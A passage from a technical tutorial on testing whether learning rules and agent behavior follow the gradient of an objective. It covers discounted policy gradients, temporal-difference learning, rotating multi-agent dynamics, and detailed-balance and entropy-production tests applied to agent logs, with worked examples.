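$$F(\theta) = \sum_s d(s)\,\nabla V(s), \qquad d(s) = P(S_0 = s) + (1 - \gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1} P(S_t = s).$$

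Each $\nabla V(s)$ is a gradient, and their weighted sum would be one too if the weights $d(s)$ were fixed. But the weights depend on $\theta$, because $\theta$ affects where the agent goes, and $F$ has no term for how they change. In the two-state example, the weight of state 2 is $(1 - \gamma)\sigma(a)$. At $\gamma = 1$, the weights reduce to the starting probabilities, so $F$ is the exact gradient of the undiscounted return.

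### An update that leads to the worst policy

In another example from the same paper, ignoring the change in the weights gives a bad result. The agent has a single parameter $\theta$ and chooses action 1 with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ in every state, with $\gamma = 0$. At the first choice, the reward is $+1$ for action 1 and $-1$ for action 2. At the second, it is $-2$ for action 1 and $+2$ for action 2, but action 1 then leads to a reward of $+100$ and action 2 to one of $-100$. Always choosing action 1 is best whether one counts only the first reward or all of them.

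With $\gamma = 0$, $Q$ contains only the immediate reward. The first choice contributes $2p(1-p)$ to the update and the second contributes $-4p(1-p)$, so

$$F = -2p(1-p) < 0.$$

The parameter falls forever, and the agent ends up always choosing action 2. Its discounted return tends to $-1$ and its undiscounted return to $-99$, the lowest values any policy can have. The outer factor would have prevented this by giving the second choice a weight of zero.

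This update passes the cross-derivative check. It has only one parameter, so it must be the derivative of some function, in this case $-2p$. The agent is climbing an objective, but it is one that nobody wanted, and it leads to the worst policy.

A later paper, *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022), treats $F$ as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. In this example that gradient is $198p(1-p)$, so the bias is large enough to reverse the direction of learning.

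The damage depends on the states sharing a parameter. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, prove that updates in the direction of $F$ reach the best possible return if every state has its own parameters and an episode can begin in any state. Neural networks share parameters between states, and for them Wang and colleagues bound the distance between the normalised $F$ and the normalised correct gradient by a constant times $1 - \gamma$. In tasks that end, the constant grows with the square of a bound on the expected episode length. This is compatible with Nota and Thomas's remark that similar failures can occur in long tasks even at $\gamma = 0.99$. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with neural networks on three small tasks, dropping the outer factor sometimes made learning faster, mostly at the lower discount factors.

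Nota and Thomas also examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library. All eight omit the outer factor, only one of their papers mentions it, and two papers wrongly present the result as the gradient of the discounted return. In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas caution that the theorem does not automatically apply to these complete algorithms, several of which reuse old data, rescale the update or add a bonus for randomness. PPO, one of the most widely used, repeatedly climbs a temporary objective built from a fixed batch of data. Each of those objectives has a gradient, even if climbing them in sequence does not amount to climbing a single objective.

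The problem disappears when an episode has only one step, because the outer factor is then 1. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) analyses language models in this setting, treating a whole answer as one action and rewarding correct answers. Let $q$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. REINFORCE climbs the average of $q$ over questions, and GRPO climbs something close to the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{q}$. The slope of $\arcsin\sqrt{q}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{q(1-q)})$, so a small gain on a question the model gets right 1% of the time counts about five times as much as an equal gain at 50%. Both rules have an objective, but a developer would be wrong to assume that GRPO's is average accuracy.

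### Temporal-difference learning

*Temporal-difference learning* predicts returns and leaves the policy alone. It keeps an estimate $V_\theta(s)$ of the expected discounted return from each state. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma V_\theta(s') - V_\theta(s)\bigr)\,\nabla V_\theta(s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. This moves the estimate for $s$ toward $r + \gamma V_\theta(s')$, but it ignores the fact that the same change in $\theta$ may also move $V_\theta(s')$.

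Suppose each state has its own parameter $V_i$. If the agent is in state $i$ a fraction $p_i$ of the time, collects an average reward $R_i$ there and moves to $k$ with probability $P_{ik}$, the average update is

$$f_i = p_i\Bigl(R_i + \gamma\sum_k P_{ik}V_k - V_i\Bigr).$$

Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial V_j} - \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial V_i} = \gamma\,(p_iP_{ij} - p_jP_{ji}) = \gamma J_{ij}.$$

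The mismatch in the learning rule is the discount factor times the probability current in the agent's behavior. For the agent that circulates through three rooms, with 0.2 net crossings per step at each doorway, the mismatch is 0.18 at $\gamma = 0.9$. When the behavior obeys detailed balance, the mismatch is zero. *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (Ollivier, 2018) proves that in this case the average update is an exact gradient step on a measure of prediction error, even if a neural network computes the estimates.

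Most policies do not obey detailed balance, yet the method often works. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that it converges when the estimate is linear in the parameters, the data come from the policy whose returns it predicts, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The final error is at most a fixed multiple, depending on $\gamma$, of the smallest error any parameters could achieve.

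Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, explain why the missing gradient does no harm. In the linear case the average update is $-B(\theta - \theta^*)$, where $\theta^*$ is the limit and the matrix $B$ need not be symmetric. The squared distance to the limit changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12|\theta - \theta^*|^2 = -(\theta - \theta^*)^\top B\,(\theta - \theta^*) = -(\theta - \theta^*)^\top\,\tfrac12(B + B^\top)\,(\theta - \theta^*).$$

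The antisymmetric part of $B$ cancels. Liu and Olshevsky show that the remainder is a weighted sum of squared differences between the current and final estimates, so the distance between them keeps shrinking. This argument depends on linearity, and temporal-difference learning can diverge with nonlinear estimates, such as those of a neural network.

### Several learners at once

Two learners can each follow an exact gradient while the pair follows none. Let one player control $x$ and receive a payoff of $xy$, and let the other control $y$ and receive $-xy$. If each climbs its own payoff, then

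$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{\partial (xy)}{\partial x} = y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{\partial (-xy)}{\partial y} = -x.$$

The curl is $-2$. The squared distance from the origin, $x^2 + y^2$, changes at the rate $2xy - 2xy = 0$, so the pair circles the origin forever. When both numbers are positive, the first player raises $x$ to gain more and the second lowers $y$ to lose less. Once $y$ is negative, the first player starts lowering $x$. The pair eventually returns to its starting point, so it also fails the test of steady ascent. Computers take finite steps, and each step along the tangent ends outside the circle, so the pair moves away from the origin. In a simulation in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the distance from the origin grew from 0.707 to 3.825 in 200 steps.

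Conflict alone does not cause rotation. If one player receives $x^2 + y^2$ and the other loses the same amount, their interests are exactly opposed, but the joint update $(2x, -2y)$ is the gradient of $x^2 - y^2$. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, give this example in an extended account of a method first published in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018). They take the matrix $G$ of derivatives of the joint update and split it into

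$$G = \tfrac12(G + G^\top) + \tfrac12(G - G^\top).$$

If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the players are jointly climbing one function, and the game is a *potential game*. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, the joint update keeps a constant length, as in the $xy$ game. Letcher and colleagues use the antisymmetric part to correct the update. In the $xy$ game, their correction adds a pull toward the origin, which turns the circle into an inward spiral. The correction takes about as much computation as two extra backward passes through the networks, because the computer can multiply the antisymmetric part by the update without writing out the matrix. A non-zero product also proves that the cross-derivatives do not match, so the check is practical for large networks. *MultiLRSGA* (2026) extends an approximation of the correction that needs less computation to many players.

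A matrix of derivatives can always be split into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. But as *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out, a game's update cannot in general be split into one update whose matrix is symmetric and another whose matrix is antisymmetric. In *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning*, Zhang, Imani and colleagues (2026) instead look for the gradient closest to the joint update, on average over the region that training visits. If the remainder does not sum to zero around every loop, the agents are not following the gradient of a common objective. Zhang and colleagues note that this can happen even when all the agents share one reward, because their estimated updates need not match its exact gradient.

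They also trained agents on the gradient part alone in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. Scores run from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best. Their best version scored 100 in all three games they highlight, while the standard method they had modified averaged 90. That fits the idea that rotation was slowing the agents down, though in one of the three games a simple method with independent learners also scored 100.

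*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) measures how close a game with finitely many moves is to a potential game, on a scale from 0 to 1. In randomly generated games, learning rarely converged when the score was below 0.4 and mostly did when it was above 0.6. A game can still score below 1 without any cycling. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) describes a family of scheduling games that are not exact potential games, although every move that benefits the player who makes it raises the same function. The rotating part of these games changes how much a player gains from a move, but it cannot make the players cycle if they move one at a time.

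### From the learning rule to the trained agent

If the check fails, the average update is not the slope of any function of the parameters, in the units used. Convergence proofs for gradient ascent then don't apply, and the developer needs another argument, such as the shrinking-distance argument used for temporal-difference learning. The check does not show whether the agent learns anything useful. The two-state agent learns to collect the reward even though it fails the check, and the agent with one shared parameter passes but learns the worst policy.

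The check also does not describe what the agent does after training, when the parameters stay fixed and only the agent's situation in the world changes. Suppose a developer gives the three-room agent a reward of 1 for every clockwise move and trains it with the exact gradient of its expected return. The learning rule passes the check because it is a gradient, but the trained agent walks clockwise forever, with a current of up to $1/3$ of a crossing per step at each doorway. The two-state agent's learning rule has no objective, yet the trained agent goes straight to the reward and stops. An evaluator therefore cannot infer circulating behavior from a curl in the learning rule, or the reverse. Temporal-difference learning with one parameter per state is an exception, because its formula contains the current explicitly.

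Some agents keep learning while they act. Bichler and colleagues mention programs that set prices on online platforms or bid for advertising space, and say that such programs might make prices cycle. A record of those prices would be evidence about the joint learning rule, but as in the $xy$ game, every seller could be climbing its own profit the whole time.

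## Choosing the states, the time step and the data

The evidence has to come from a record of what the agent did, because a trained agent's behavior has no known formula to differentiate. Before testing, the analyst has to decide which variables to record, how to group them, how often to sample them and which runs to pool. A poor choice can make a current appear in a system that has none, or hide a real one.

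### Variables that change sign when time runs backwards

Like the ball rolling in a bowl, a weight on a spring in a warm fluid traces loops in a plot of velocity against position. In units where the mass and the stiffness of the spring are 1, the weight's position $x$ and velocity $v$ obey

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -x - \gamma v + \sqrt{2\gamma T}\,\xi(t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the friction and $T$ the temperature. The spring force has a potential, and only heat keeps the weight moving. In the long run the two variables follow the bell-shaped distribution $p \propto e^{-(x^2+v^2)/2T}$, and the formula for the current gives

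$$J = (v,\,-x)\,p.$$

Position can only increase while velocity is positive and only decrease while velocity is negative, so the weight circles clockwise in the plane of position and velocity, on average once every $2\pi$ time units, whatever the friction. An ordinary test for a current would therefore wrongly reject equilibrium.

If we play a film of the weight backwards, the weight passes through the same positions in the opposite order, and its velocity at each position changes sign. Reversing the order makes the clockwise loop anticlockwise, but changing the sign of $v$ makes it clockwise again, so the film looks the same in both directions.

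Physicists call a variable *odd* if it changes sign under time reversal, as velocity does, and *even* if it does not. *Entropy production in linear Langevin systems* (2015) gives a recipe for separating the reversible and irreversible parts of the motion when a state contains both kinds. Let $E$ be the diagonal matrix with $+1$ for each even variable and $-1$ for each odd one, and split the drift into

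$$f^{\text{rev}}(x) = \tfrac12\left[f(x) - E f(Ex)\right], \qquad f^{\text{irr}}(x) = \tfrac12\left[f(x) + E f(Ex)\right].$$

For the weight, $f^{\text{rev}} = (v, -x)$ and $f^{\text{irr}} = (0, -\gamma v)$. The reversible part carries the whole current. The irreversible current is zero because friction exactly offsets the spreading caused by the noise. *Entropic bounds on currents in Langevin systems* (2018) shows that entropy production depends only on the irreversible current.

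Ignoring the sign change can also produce a false pass. Suppose a constant force drags a particle through a fluid, and the observer records only its velocity, which fluctuates around a positive average. This record satisfies the usual balance condition because it is one-dimensional. But a reversed film of the particle would show a negative average velocity, so it would be easy to distinguish from the original. *Minimum entropy production principle from a dynamical fluctuation law* discusses this case.

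In an agent's logs, the odd variables are mostly rates and differences, such as the change in an account balance since the last step. In a plot of the number of failing tests against its latest change, the path will circulate for any agent whose count goes up and down. The simplest remedy is to keep the levels and drop the differences.

Some variables, such as an agent's note of what it will do next, have no obvious reversal rule. Dieball and Godec (2024), in *Perspective*, compare memory to the persistence of a moving body, but warn that one cannot in general just flip the sign of memory. An agent's note "run the tests" comes before the tests in the real record and after them in the reversed one, so including such notes in the state would make almost any agent look irreversible, whatever objective it was climbing.

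### Grouping and noise can hide a current

Analysts usually group detailed states into broader ones, which physicists call *coarse-graining*, and they sometimes assign the wrong group. Let $P(x, x')$ be the probability of finding the system in $x$ at one reading and in $x'$ at the next, and let $R(y \mid x)$ be the probability of recording the label $y$ when the true state is $x$. If each error depends only on the state at that moment, then

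$$P(y, y') = \sum_{x,\,x'} R(y \mid x)\,R(y' \mid x')\,P(x, x').$$

In a stationary reversible process, $P(x, x') = P(x', x)$, so $P(y, y') = P(y', y)$. The same argument works for longer sequences, and grouping without errors is the special case in which every $R$ is 0 or 1. Gingrich, Igoshin and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Thermodynamic inference from noisy single-molecule time series* to prove that neither measurement noise nor infrequent readings can create irreversibility, but they can hide much of it. Suppose a sensor follows the agent that moves clockwise among three rooms with probability 0.8, and the sensor reports each of the two wrong rooms with probability 0.1. The apparent net flow at each doorway drops from 0.2 to 0.098 crossings per step, and the entropy production estimated from pairs of readings drops from 0.83 to 0.22.

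An analyst who knows the error probabilities can correct for the errors. In matrix form the formula above is $\tilde\rho = R\rho R^\top$, so $\rho = R^{-1}\tilde\rho\,(R^\top)^{-1}$ if $R$ is invertible. In a simulated ring of 20 sites, Gingrich and colleagues recovered the entropy production to within 1%, as long as the interval between readings was less than about 1.5 times the average time between moves. An evaluator who uses a classifier to label an agent's steps could estimate $R$ by labelling a sample by hand.

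### Labels that depend on the past can create one

The proof fails if a label depends on what happened earlier. For example, let $x$ be a reversible quantity that fluctuates around zero, and record it with a running average $m$ of its past, which follows $dm/dt = x - m$. The average lags behind $x$, so the pair circles anticlockwise in a plot of $m$ against $x$.

Agent logs often contain such labels, for example the last milestone reached. Suppose an agent wanders between checkpoints A and B and keeps the label A until it arrives at B. If we reverse the raw record and apply the same rule, the agent travels from B to A and has the label B for that stretch. Reversing the labels is therefore not the same as labelling the reversed record. *Emergent memory and kinetic hysteresis in strongly driven networks* (2020) calls this *kinetic hysteresis* and concludes that one has to reverse the raw record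 before grouping it. Dieball and Godec explain that reversing only the labels can give a positive entropy production at equilibrium. According to *Milestoning Markov-jump dynamics* (2026), this can happen even when the labelled process is almost memoryless.

Milestones nevertheless avoid counting repeated border crossings. If an analyst cuts the state space into regions, a noisy trajectory that reaches a border crosses it many times in quick succession, and the count keeps growing as the readings become more frequent. Dieball and Godec simulate a particle that moves along a line and hops between two valleys. The times between label changes were far from those of a memoryless process when they cut the line at the ridge, but close when they placed milestones inside the two valleys.

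### What a memoryless model gets wrong

Grouping states usually gives the process memory, meaning that the next group depends on earlier groups as well as the current one. Suppose we divide a ring of sites into blocks. A walker who has just entered a block from the left is at its left edge, and so is more likely to leave from the left than a walker who has just entered from the right. A model that uses only the current block cannot capture this difference.

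In *Consistent Time Reversal and Reliable and Accurate Inference*, Schwarz, Kolomeisky and Godec (2024) calculate how grouping sites into blocks affects the estimated entropy production of a ring with a constant clockwise bias. With $\lambda$ sites per block, the memoryless estimate is the true value divided by $\lambda$. The same log would therefore appear twice as irreversible with blocks of three sites as with blocks of six. An estimate that also takes the previous block into account is exact for every block size.

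In a more complicated network, the memoryless estimate found 3% of the true entropy production. Conditioning on two states of history raised this to 21%, and conditioning on three raised it to 39%. With more history, the estimate levelled off at about 41% because the grouping had completely hidden the remaining cycles. In another network, the estimate with two states of history was higher than the true value, and increasing the record from $10^7$ to $10^9$ steps did not correct it. Schwarz and colleagues prove that the estimate is guaranteed to be a lower bound only with enough history. An analyst can tell that there is enough when adding more no longer changes the estimate.

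That check needs a lot of data. With ten states and three states of history, there are 10,000 possible sequences to count. Gingrich and colleagues simulated 20 million transitions of an eight-state network and still could not go beyond three steps of history. They also warn that fitting a hidden Markov model, which assumes unobserved states and estimates their transition rates, may overestimate the entropy production.

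If the process is stationary and reversible, a memoryless estimate tends to zero as the record grows, but the error bars can still be badly wrong. For example, suppose an agent walks around the three rooms and keeps its direction with probability 0.99 at each step. Both directions are equally common in the long run, and the sequence of rooms is reversible. Over 1,000 steps, the number of clockwise steps minus the number of anticlockwise steps has a standard deviation of about 300. A test that treats the steps as independent uses a standard deviation of 32, so it would reject balance in most such records. Treating whole runs, rather than steps, as independent avoids this error.

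### Moving objectives and one-way flows

All these guarantees assume a stationary process. *Algorithmic Approaches for Assessing Irreversibility in Time Series* (Zanin and Papo, 2021) points out that a non-stationary series is irreversible by definition, and an agent that climbs a fixed objective produces a non-stationary series until it arrives. For example, a hill walker who starts at the foot makes more moves up than down, so a count of transitions will show an imbalance even though the walker is doing what the null hypothesis describes.

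Agents that complete tasks produce such records by design, since every run starts with an instruction and ends with a submission. Joining the runs end to end makes the problem worse, because each reset closes a loop that the evaluator created.

An agent that always climbs its objective can still travel in a loop if the objective moves. Suppose a target $c(t)$ goes round a circle of radius 1 at angular speed $\Omega$, and the agent heads straight for it with drift $-k(x - c(t))$. At every moment the agent is climbing the objective $-\tfrac{k}{2}|x - c(t)|^2$ by the steepest route. It settles into a circle of radius $k/\sqrt{k^2 + \Omega^2}$ and trails the target by an angle of $\arctan(\Omega/k)$, which is 45 degrees if $k = \Omega$. A record of the agent's position alone shows it circling indefinitely. If the record also contains the target's position, the analyst can compare the drift at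 different places for the same $c$ and will find no curl.

An agent that is still learning can show a net flow for a similar reason, because its response to a given state changes during the recording. Two checks help to detect these problems:

- *Split halves.* Compare the time spent in each state, and the transition probabilities out of each state, between the first and second half of every run. A difference beyond the variation between runs means that the process is not stationary. This check can miss the circling target, since both halves may contain the same number of laps.
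- *Repeated starts.* Put copies of the agent into the same state at different clock times and compare what they do next. If their average next moves differ, something outside the recorded state is changing. Starting copies from different states also shows how long the agent takes to forget its starting point, and the analyst can discard that part of each run.

### How often to take a reading

Frequent readings are not always better. For a particle with constant drift, diffusion $D$ and independent measurement errors of variance $\sigma^2$, Gingrich and colleagues show that readings at intervals $\tau$ reveal a fraction

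$$\frac{D\tau}{\sigma^2 + D\tau}$$

of the entropy production. Take a walker whose random motion has $D = 1$ square metre per second, and a satellite receiver with a typical error of 3 metres. Readings every second reveal 10% of the entropy production, readings every 9 seconds 50%, and readings every 81 seconds 90%. At short intervals the walker hardly moves between readings, so most of the apparent steps are errors, which point in all directions equally.

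On a ring, long intervals cause a different problem because the agent may complete most of a lap between readings. If we record the three-room agent only every second step, two clockwise moves look like one anticlockwise move. Two clockwise moves have probability 0.64 and two anticlockwise moves have probability 0.04, so the agent appears to circulate the wrong way. In the 20-site ring, an intermediate interval worked best. In a fully connected network of eight states, Gingrich and colleagues found that longer intervals only made the estimate worse. It is therefore best to record often and repeat the analysis on every second, fourth and eighth reading.

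### The muscle stem cell study

The choice of time windows decided the result in Kimmel, Chang and colleagues' *Inferring cell state by quantitative motility analysis reveals a dynamic state system* (2018). They filmed three kinds of mouse cell: embryonic fibroblasts, both normal and altered by cancer genes; myoblasts, which are precursors of muscle; and muscle stem cells waking from dormancy. They cut each cell's track into three separate windows of 20 frames (130 minutes) each and calculated 79 features of its movement in each window, such as speed and straightness. They then reduced the features to a few main axes of variation, divided these axes into bins, and tested whether cells moved from one bin to another as often as they moved back.

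Only the stem cells showed a significant imbalance. As controls, Kimmel and colleagues simulated two random walkers. One followed fixed rules and passed the test. The other switched from a pattern with occasional long jumps to an ordinary random walk, and failed as it should. They then repeated the stem cell analysis with three overlapping windows, each starting one frame after the previous one, and the imbalance vanished. They had expected this, because the first and last windows started only 13 minutes apart and a cell was unlikely to change its way of moving in that time. The overlapping windows also covered only 22 frames of film in total, compared with 60 for the separate ones. The result therefore suggests that the change was slow, not that the stem cells were in balance.

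The comparison between cell types is less reliable. The main analysis had 1,838 stem cells without an added growth factor and 2,500 with it, but only 312 normal fibroblasts and 150 myoblasts. Kimmel and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have missed an imbalance in the fibroblasts and myoblasts.

Kimmel and colleagues also found that, at every scale where they detected an imbalance, the share of stem cells in each bin changed over time as the cells moved from a resting state toward the behavior of myoblasts. They write that unbalanced switching would require an external driving force, but cells moving down a fixed potential from a high starting point would also show unbalanced switching. The result is good evidence of a directed change, but it does not rule out a potential.

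### Why snapshots are not enough

An evaluator cannot tell whether the motion rotates from data that show where a population of agents was at several times but not which agent was which. Such data might be hourly counts of the agents in each state, or logs with the run identifiers removed.

Berman, Blickhan and Peherstorfer (2026), in *Leveraging Gauge Freedom for Learning Non-Gradient Population Dynamics of Stochastic Systems*, explain why. If $\rho$ is the density of the population and $u$ its average velocity, the snapshots constrain $u$ only through the continuity equation

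$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot(\rho u) = 0,$$

which requires that the density at a place changes by what flows in minus what flows out. We can add to $u$ any field $w$ with $\nabla\cdot(\rho w) = 0$ without changing a single snapshot. The sideways push on the hill walker, which left the cloud of positions unchanged, is such a field.

Many methods resolve the ambiguity by choosing the velocity field with the least kinetic energy, which is always a gradient. An analyst who uses such a method will find an objective whether or not the agents have one. Berman and colleagues illustrate this with a ring of bell-shaped clouds that rotates at constant speed. A gradient field that changes over time can reproduce the snapshots, but its potential has to oscillate sharply. A plain rotation also reproduces them, with only slightly more kinetic energy.

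Their own method lets the user penalise kinetic energy, curl or divergence instead of forcing the field to be a gradient. For particles carried by a simulated turbulent fluid, the divergence penalty gave the most realistic paths. They chose it knowing that the fluid was incompressible, and they state that choosing among fields that fit the snapshots equally well requires knowledge of trajectories. For an AI agent, a large set of pairs, each giving one agent's state before and after a step, is enough to estimate a drift and its curl.

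### A checklist for recording an agent's runs

- Store raw events with a time, a step number and a run identifier, and do the grouping later. For a language-model agent, this means keeping the full text and every tool call.
- Record whatever the agent can change, such as files and balances, and whatever could change its goal, such as new instructions or the position of a target.
- Freeze the agent's parameters during the recording. If it keeps a memory between runs, either clear the memory or save its contents as part of the state.
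- Mark every variable that is a rate or a difference, and every label that depends on earlier events. Apply history-dependent labelling rules separately to the raw record and to its reversal.
- Have two people or programs label the same sample of steps independently, to get an idea of the error rate.
- Start runs from several different states, let some continue well past the point where the agent seems to have settled, and log every reset as an event.
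- Put a simulated agent that obeys detailed balance and one that circulates through the same analysis. *Cage Breaking Far from Equilibrium* (2026) includes such a control, a simulation near equilibrium whose estimated entropy production was indistinguishable from zero after resampling.
- Choose the groups, the time step and the length of history on pilot runs, then test on new ones. Otherwise the analyst can keep trying combinations until one of them shows a loop.

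## Discrete states: counting transitions and summing round loops

Once the analyst has chosen a list of states and a time step, the log becomes a sequence of state labels. Testing for detailed balance then consists mostly of counting the moves in each direction between each pair of states.

### From a log to a current

1. List the state at each reading. If the agent has not moved since the last reading, record a step from that state to itself.
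2. Count $N_{ij}$, the number of steps from state $i$ to state $j$. Let $n_i$ be the number of steps that start in $i$, and $n$ the total.
3. Estimate the fraction of time spent in each state as $p_i = n_i/n$, and each transition probability as $P_{ij} = N_{ij}/n_i$.
4. For each pair of states, compute the net current $J_{ij} = (N_{ij} - N_{ji})/n$.
5. For each closed loop $i_1 \to i_2 \to \dots \to i_m \to i_1$, compute the *loop sum*

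$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log\frac{P_{i_k i_{k+1}}}{P_{i_{k+1} i_k}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log\frac{N_{i_k i_{k+1}}}{N_{i_{k+1} i_k}}, \qquad i_{m+1} = i_1.$$

6. Attach an error to every current and every loop sum.

The two forms of the loop sum are equal because each $n_i$ appears once in a forward probability and once in a backward one, so it cancels.

Consider an agent that moves among three rooms in a ring. At each step it goes clockwise with probability 0.5, goes anticlockwise with probability 0.3 and stays put with probability 0.2. It spends a third of its time in each room, so the net current through each doorway is $(0.5 - 0.3)/3 \approx 0.067$ crossings per step, or one lap every 15 steps. The loop sum is $3\log(0.5/0.3) \approx 1.53$, which means that a clockwise lap in three steps is $e^{1.53} \approx 4.6$ times as likely as an anticlockwise one. With a single loop, the entropy production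 is the loop sum times the current, here about 0.10 nats per step. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

### Kolmogorov's criterion

The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov showed that a Markov process obeys detailed balance exactly when, for every closed loop, the product of the transition probabilities is the same in both directions. For three states this means

$$P_{12}P_{23}P_{31} = P_{13}P_{32}P_{21}.$$

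After taking logarithms, the criterion is that every loop sum is zero. This is the discrete version of the rule that a gradient integrates to zero around any closed path.

If every loop sum is zero, the analyst can build an objective $h$ from the transition probabilities. The analyst picks a starting state, sets $h = 0$ there, and finds $h$ at any other state by adding up $\log(P_{ij}/P_{ji})$ over the steps of a path from the start. Every path to a given state gives the same total, because going out along one path and back along another forms a loop, which sums to zero. Detailed balance gives $P_{ij}/P_{ji} = p_j/p_i$, so $h$ is the logarithm of how often the agent visits each state, up to a constant, and the physicists' potential is $-h$.

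For example, suppose an agent in room A moves to B with probability 0.4 and to C with probability 0.6. From B it moves to A with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.3, and from C it moves to each of the other rooms with probability 0.1. The path from A to B gives $h(B) = \log(0.4/0.2) = \log 2$. Continuing to C gives $h(C) = \log 2 + \log(0.3/0.1) = \log 6$. The direct path from A to C also gives $\log(0.6/0.1) = \log 6$. In the long run the agent spends one ninth of its time in A, two ninths in B and six ninths in C.

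Two states cannot form a loop, and neither can states connected in a chain or a branching tree. Without loops, a process always obeys detailed balance, provided that the agent can make every move in both directions.

Loop sums also help with short runs that have not settled. Suppose an evaluator pools many short runs of this agent, all starting in A, and the pooled log has 300 steps that start in A, 100 that start in B and 100 that start in C. The expected counts are 120 moves from A to B and 20 back, 30 from B to C and 10 back, and 10 from C to A against 180 the other way. Every pair looks badly out of balance, because the agent is still on its way from A to the rooms it prefers. But the loop sum is

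$$\log\left(\frac{120}{20}\times\frac{30}{10}\times\frac{10}{180}\right) = \log 1 = 0.$$

Unlike a net current, a loop sum does not require a stationary process, only transition probabilities that stay fixed during the recording.

### How long the record has to be

In an average record of 100 steps, the ring agent makes about 50 clockwise moves and 30 anticlockwise ones. If both directions were equally likely, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{80} \approx 8.9$. The difference of 20 is $z \approx 2.2$ standard deviations from zero, which a balanced agent would exceed in one direction or the other about 2.5% of the time. Roughly four in ten records of this length would fall short of the usual threshold of 1.96, and the analyst would miss the rotation.

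In 3,000 steps, the agent makes about 1,500 clockwise moves and 900 anticlockwise ones. The difference is now 600, with a standard deviation of about 49, so $z \approx 12$. The current is as weak as before, but the difference is now too large to attribute to chance.

For a memoryless agent, the standard error of a loop sum is approximately

$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(\frac{1}{N_{i_k i_{k+1}}} + \frac{1}{N_{i_{k+1} i_k}}\right)}.$$

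After 100 steps, each doorway of the ring has about 17 clockwise crossings and 10 anticlockwise ones, so the loop sum is $1.53 \pm 0.69$. After 3,000 steps it is $1.53 \pm 0.13$. The smallest count in the loop contributes most of the error, so one rarely used transition can make the whole estimate imprecise.

The error on the net flow through a single doorway is harder to estimate because the crossings are not independent. In a balanced ring of three rooms, an agent that has just gone through a doorway is three times as likely to come back through it next as to go all the way round and through it again. The net count therefore fluctuates less than it would if the crossings were independent coin tosses. Treating the 27 or so crossings as independent would give the net flow of about 7 a standard deviation of 5.2 and a $z$ of only 1.3. The correct standard deviation is 3.0, which brings $z$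 back to 2.2.

Gnesotto and colleagues handle such correlations with a *bootstrap*, which estimates an error by resampling the data many times. They list the transitions in order, randomly draw short runs of consecutive transitions until the new list is as long as the original, and recompute the currents. Their error bars shrank substantially when they drew transitions in pairs instead of one at a time, and longer runs made little further difference. An agent with a long memory, like the earlier one that rarely changed direction, can require much longer runs.

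### Moves that go only one way

If a log contains moves from $i$ to $j$ but none from $j$ to $i$, the loop sum is infinite. Wan and Goldstein (2018) ran into this problem in *Time Irreversibility and Criticality in the Motility of a Flagellate Microorganism*, which studies an alga that swims with eight flagella. They sorted its behavior by speed into stops, forward runs and shocks, which are jerks lasting about a twentieth of a second in which the flagella reverse their beat. They recorded 1,377 transitions in 233 cells. A stopped cell nearly always started moving with a shock, and about a fifth of runs ended in a stop. Every shock led to a run, so none led directly to a stop.

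The product of probabilities round the loop from stop to shock to run and back to stop is $0.94 \times 1 \times 0.21 \approx 0.20$, although the paper prints 0.187. The product in the other direction is zero. The published rates imply that roughly 120 stops ended in a shock, while none of about 600 shocks ended in a stop. Under detailed balance, these two transitions would be about equally frequent, so these counts are overwhelming evidence against it.

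The size of the violation is much less certain. Wan and Goldstein assumed that the missing transition happens once every 78.17 seconds, the length of their longest track, and reported an entropy production of 0.249, but their formula combines fractions of time with probabilities per transition. Under the same assumption, their published rates give about 0.4 nats per second. If the transition instead happens once in the whole recording, roughly 10,000 seconds, the result is about 0.8, and the true value could be higher if the transition is rarer.

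A common fix is to add a small number, called a *pseudocount*, to every count so that none is zero. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues add 1. For the ring agent after 100 steps, this lowers the loop sum slightly, from 1.53 to 1.42. But three moves one way and none back then give a log-ratio of $\log(4/1) \approx 1.39$, nearly as large as the ring's whole loop sum. Adding one half instead of 1 raises that log-ratio to 1.95. Log-ratios this large can easily arise by chance, because in a balanced ring of three rooms, the first three crossings of a doorway all go the same way about once in 16 times. Any loop sum that depends on a pseudocount should be reported with the raw counts.

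### Many loops at once

Ten fully connected states have 556,014 loops that visit no state twice, but the analyst needs to test only 36 of them. *A method for calculating entropy production without knowing transition rates* (Biddle, 2026) describes the standard way to choose them. The analyst starts with a *spanning tree*, a set of links that joins all the states without forming a loop. Each link outside the tree closes exactly one loop with links of the tree. The ten states have 45 links, 9 of which form the tree, which leaves 36 links and so 36 loops. Every other loop sum is a combination of these 36 sums, so if these are all zero, every loop sum is zero.

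The entropy production follows from the same set. For each loop $\alpha$, take its loop sum $A_\alpha$ and the net current $J_\alpha$ through the link that closed it:

$$e_p = \sum_\alpha A_\alpha J_\alpha.$$

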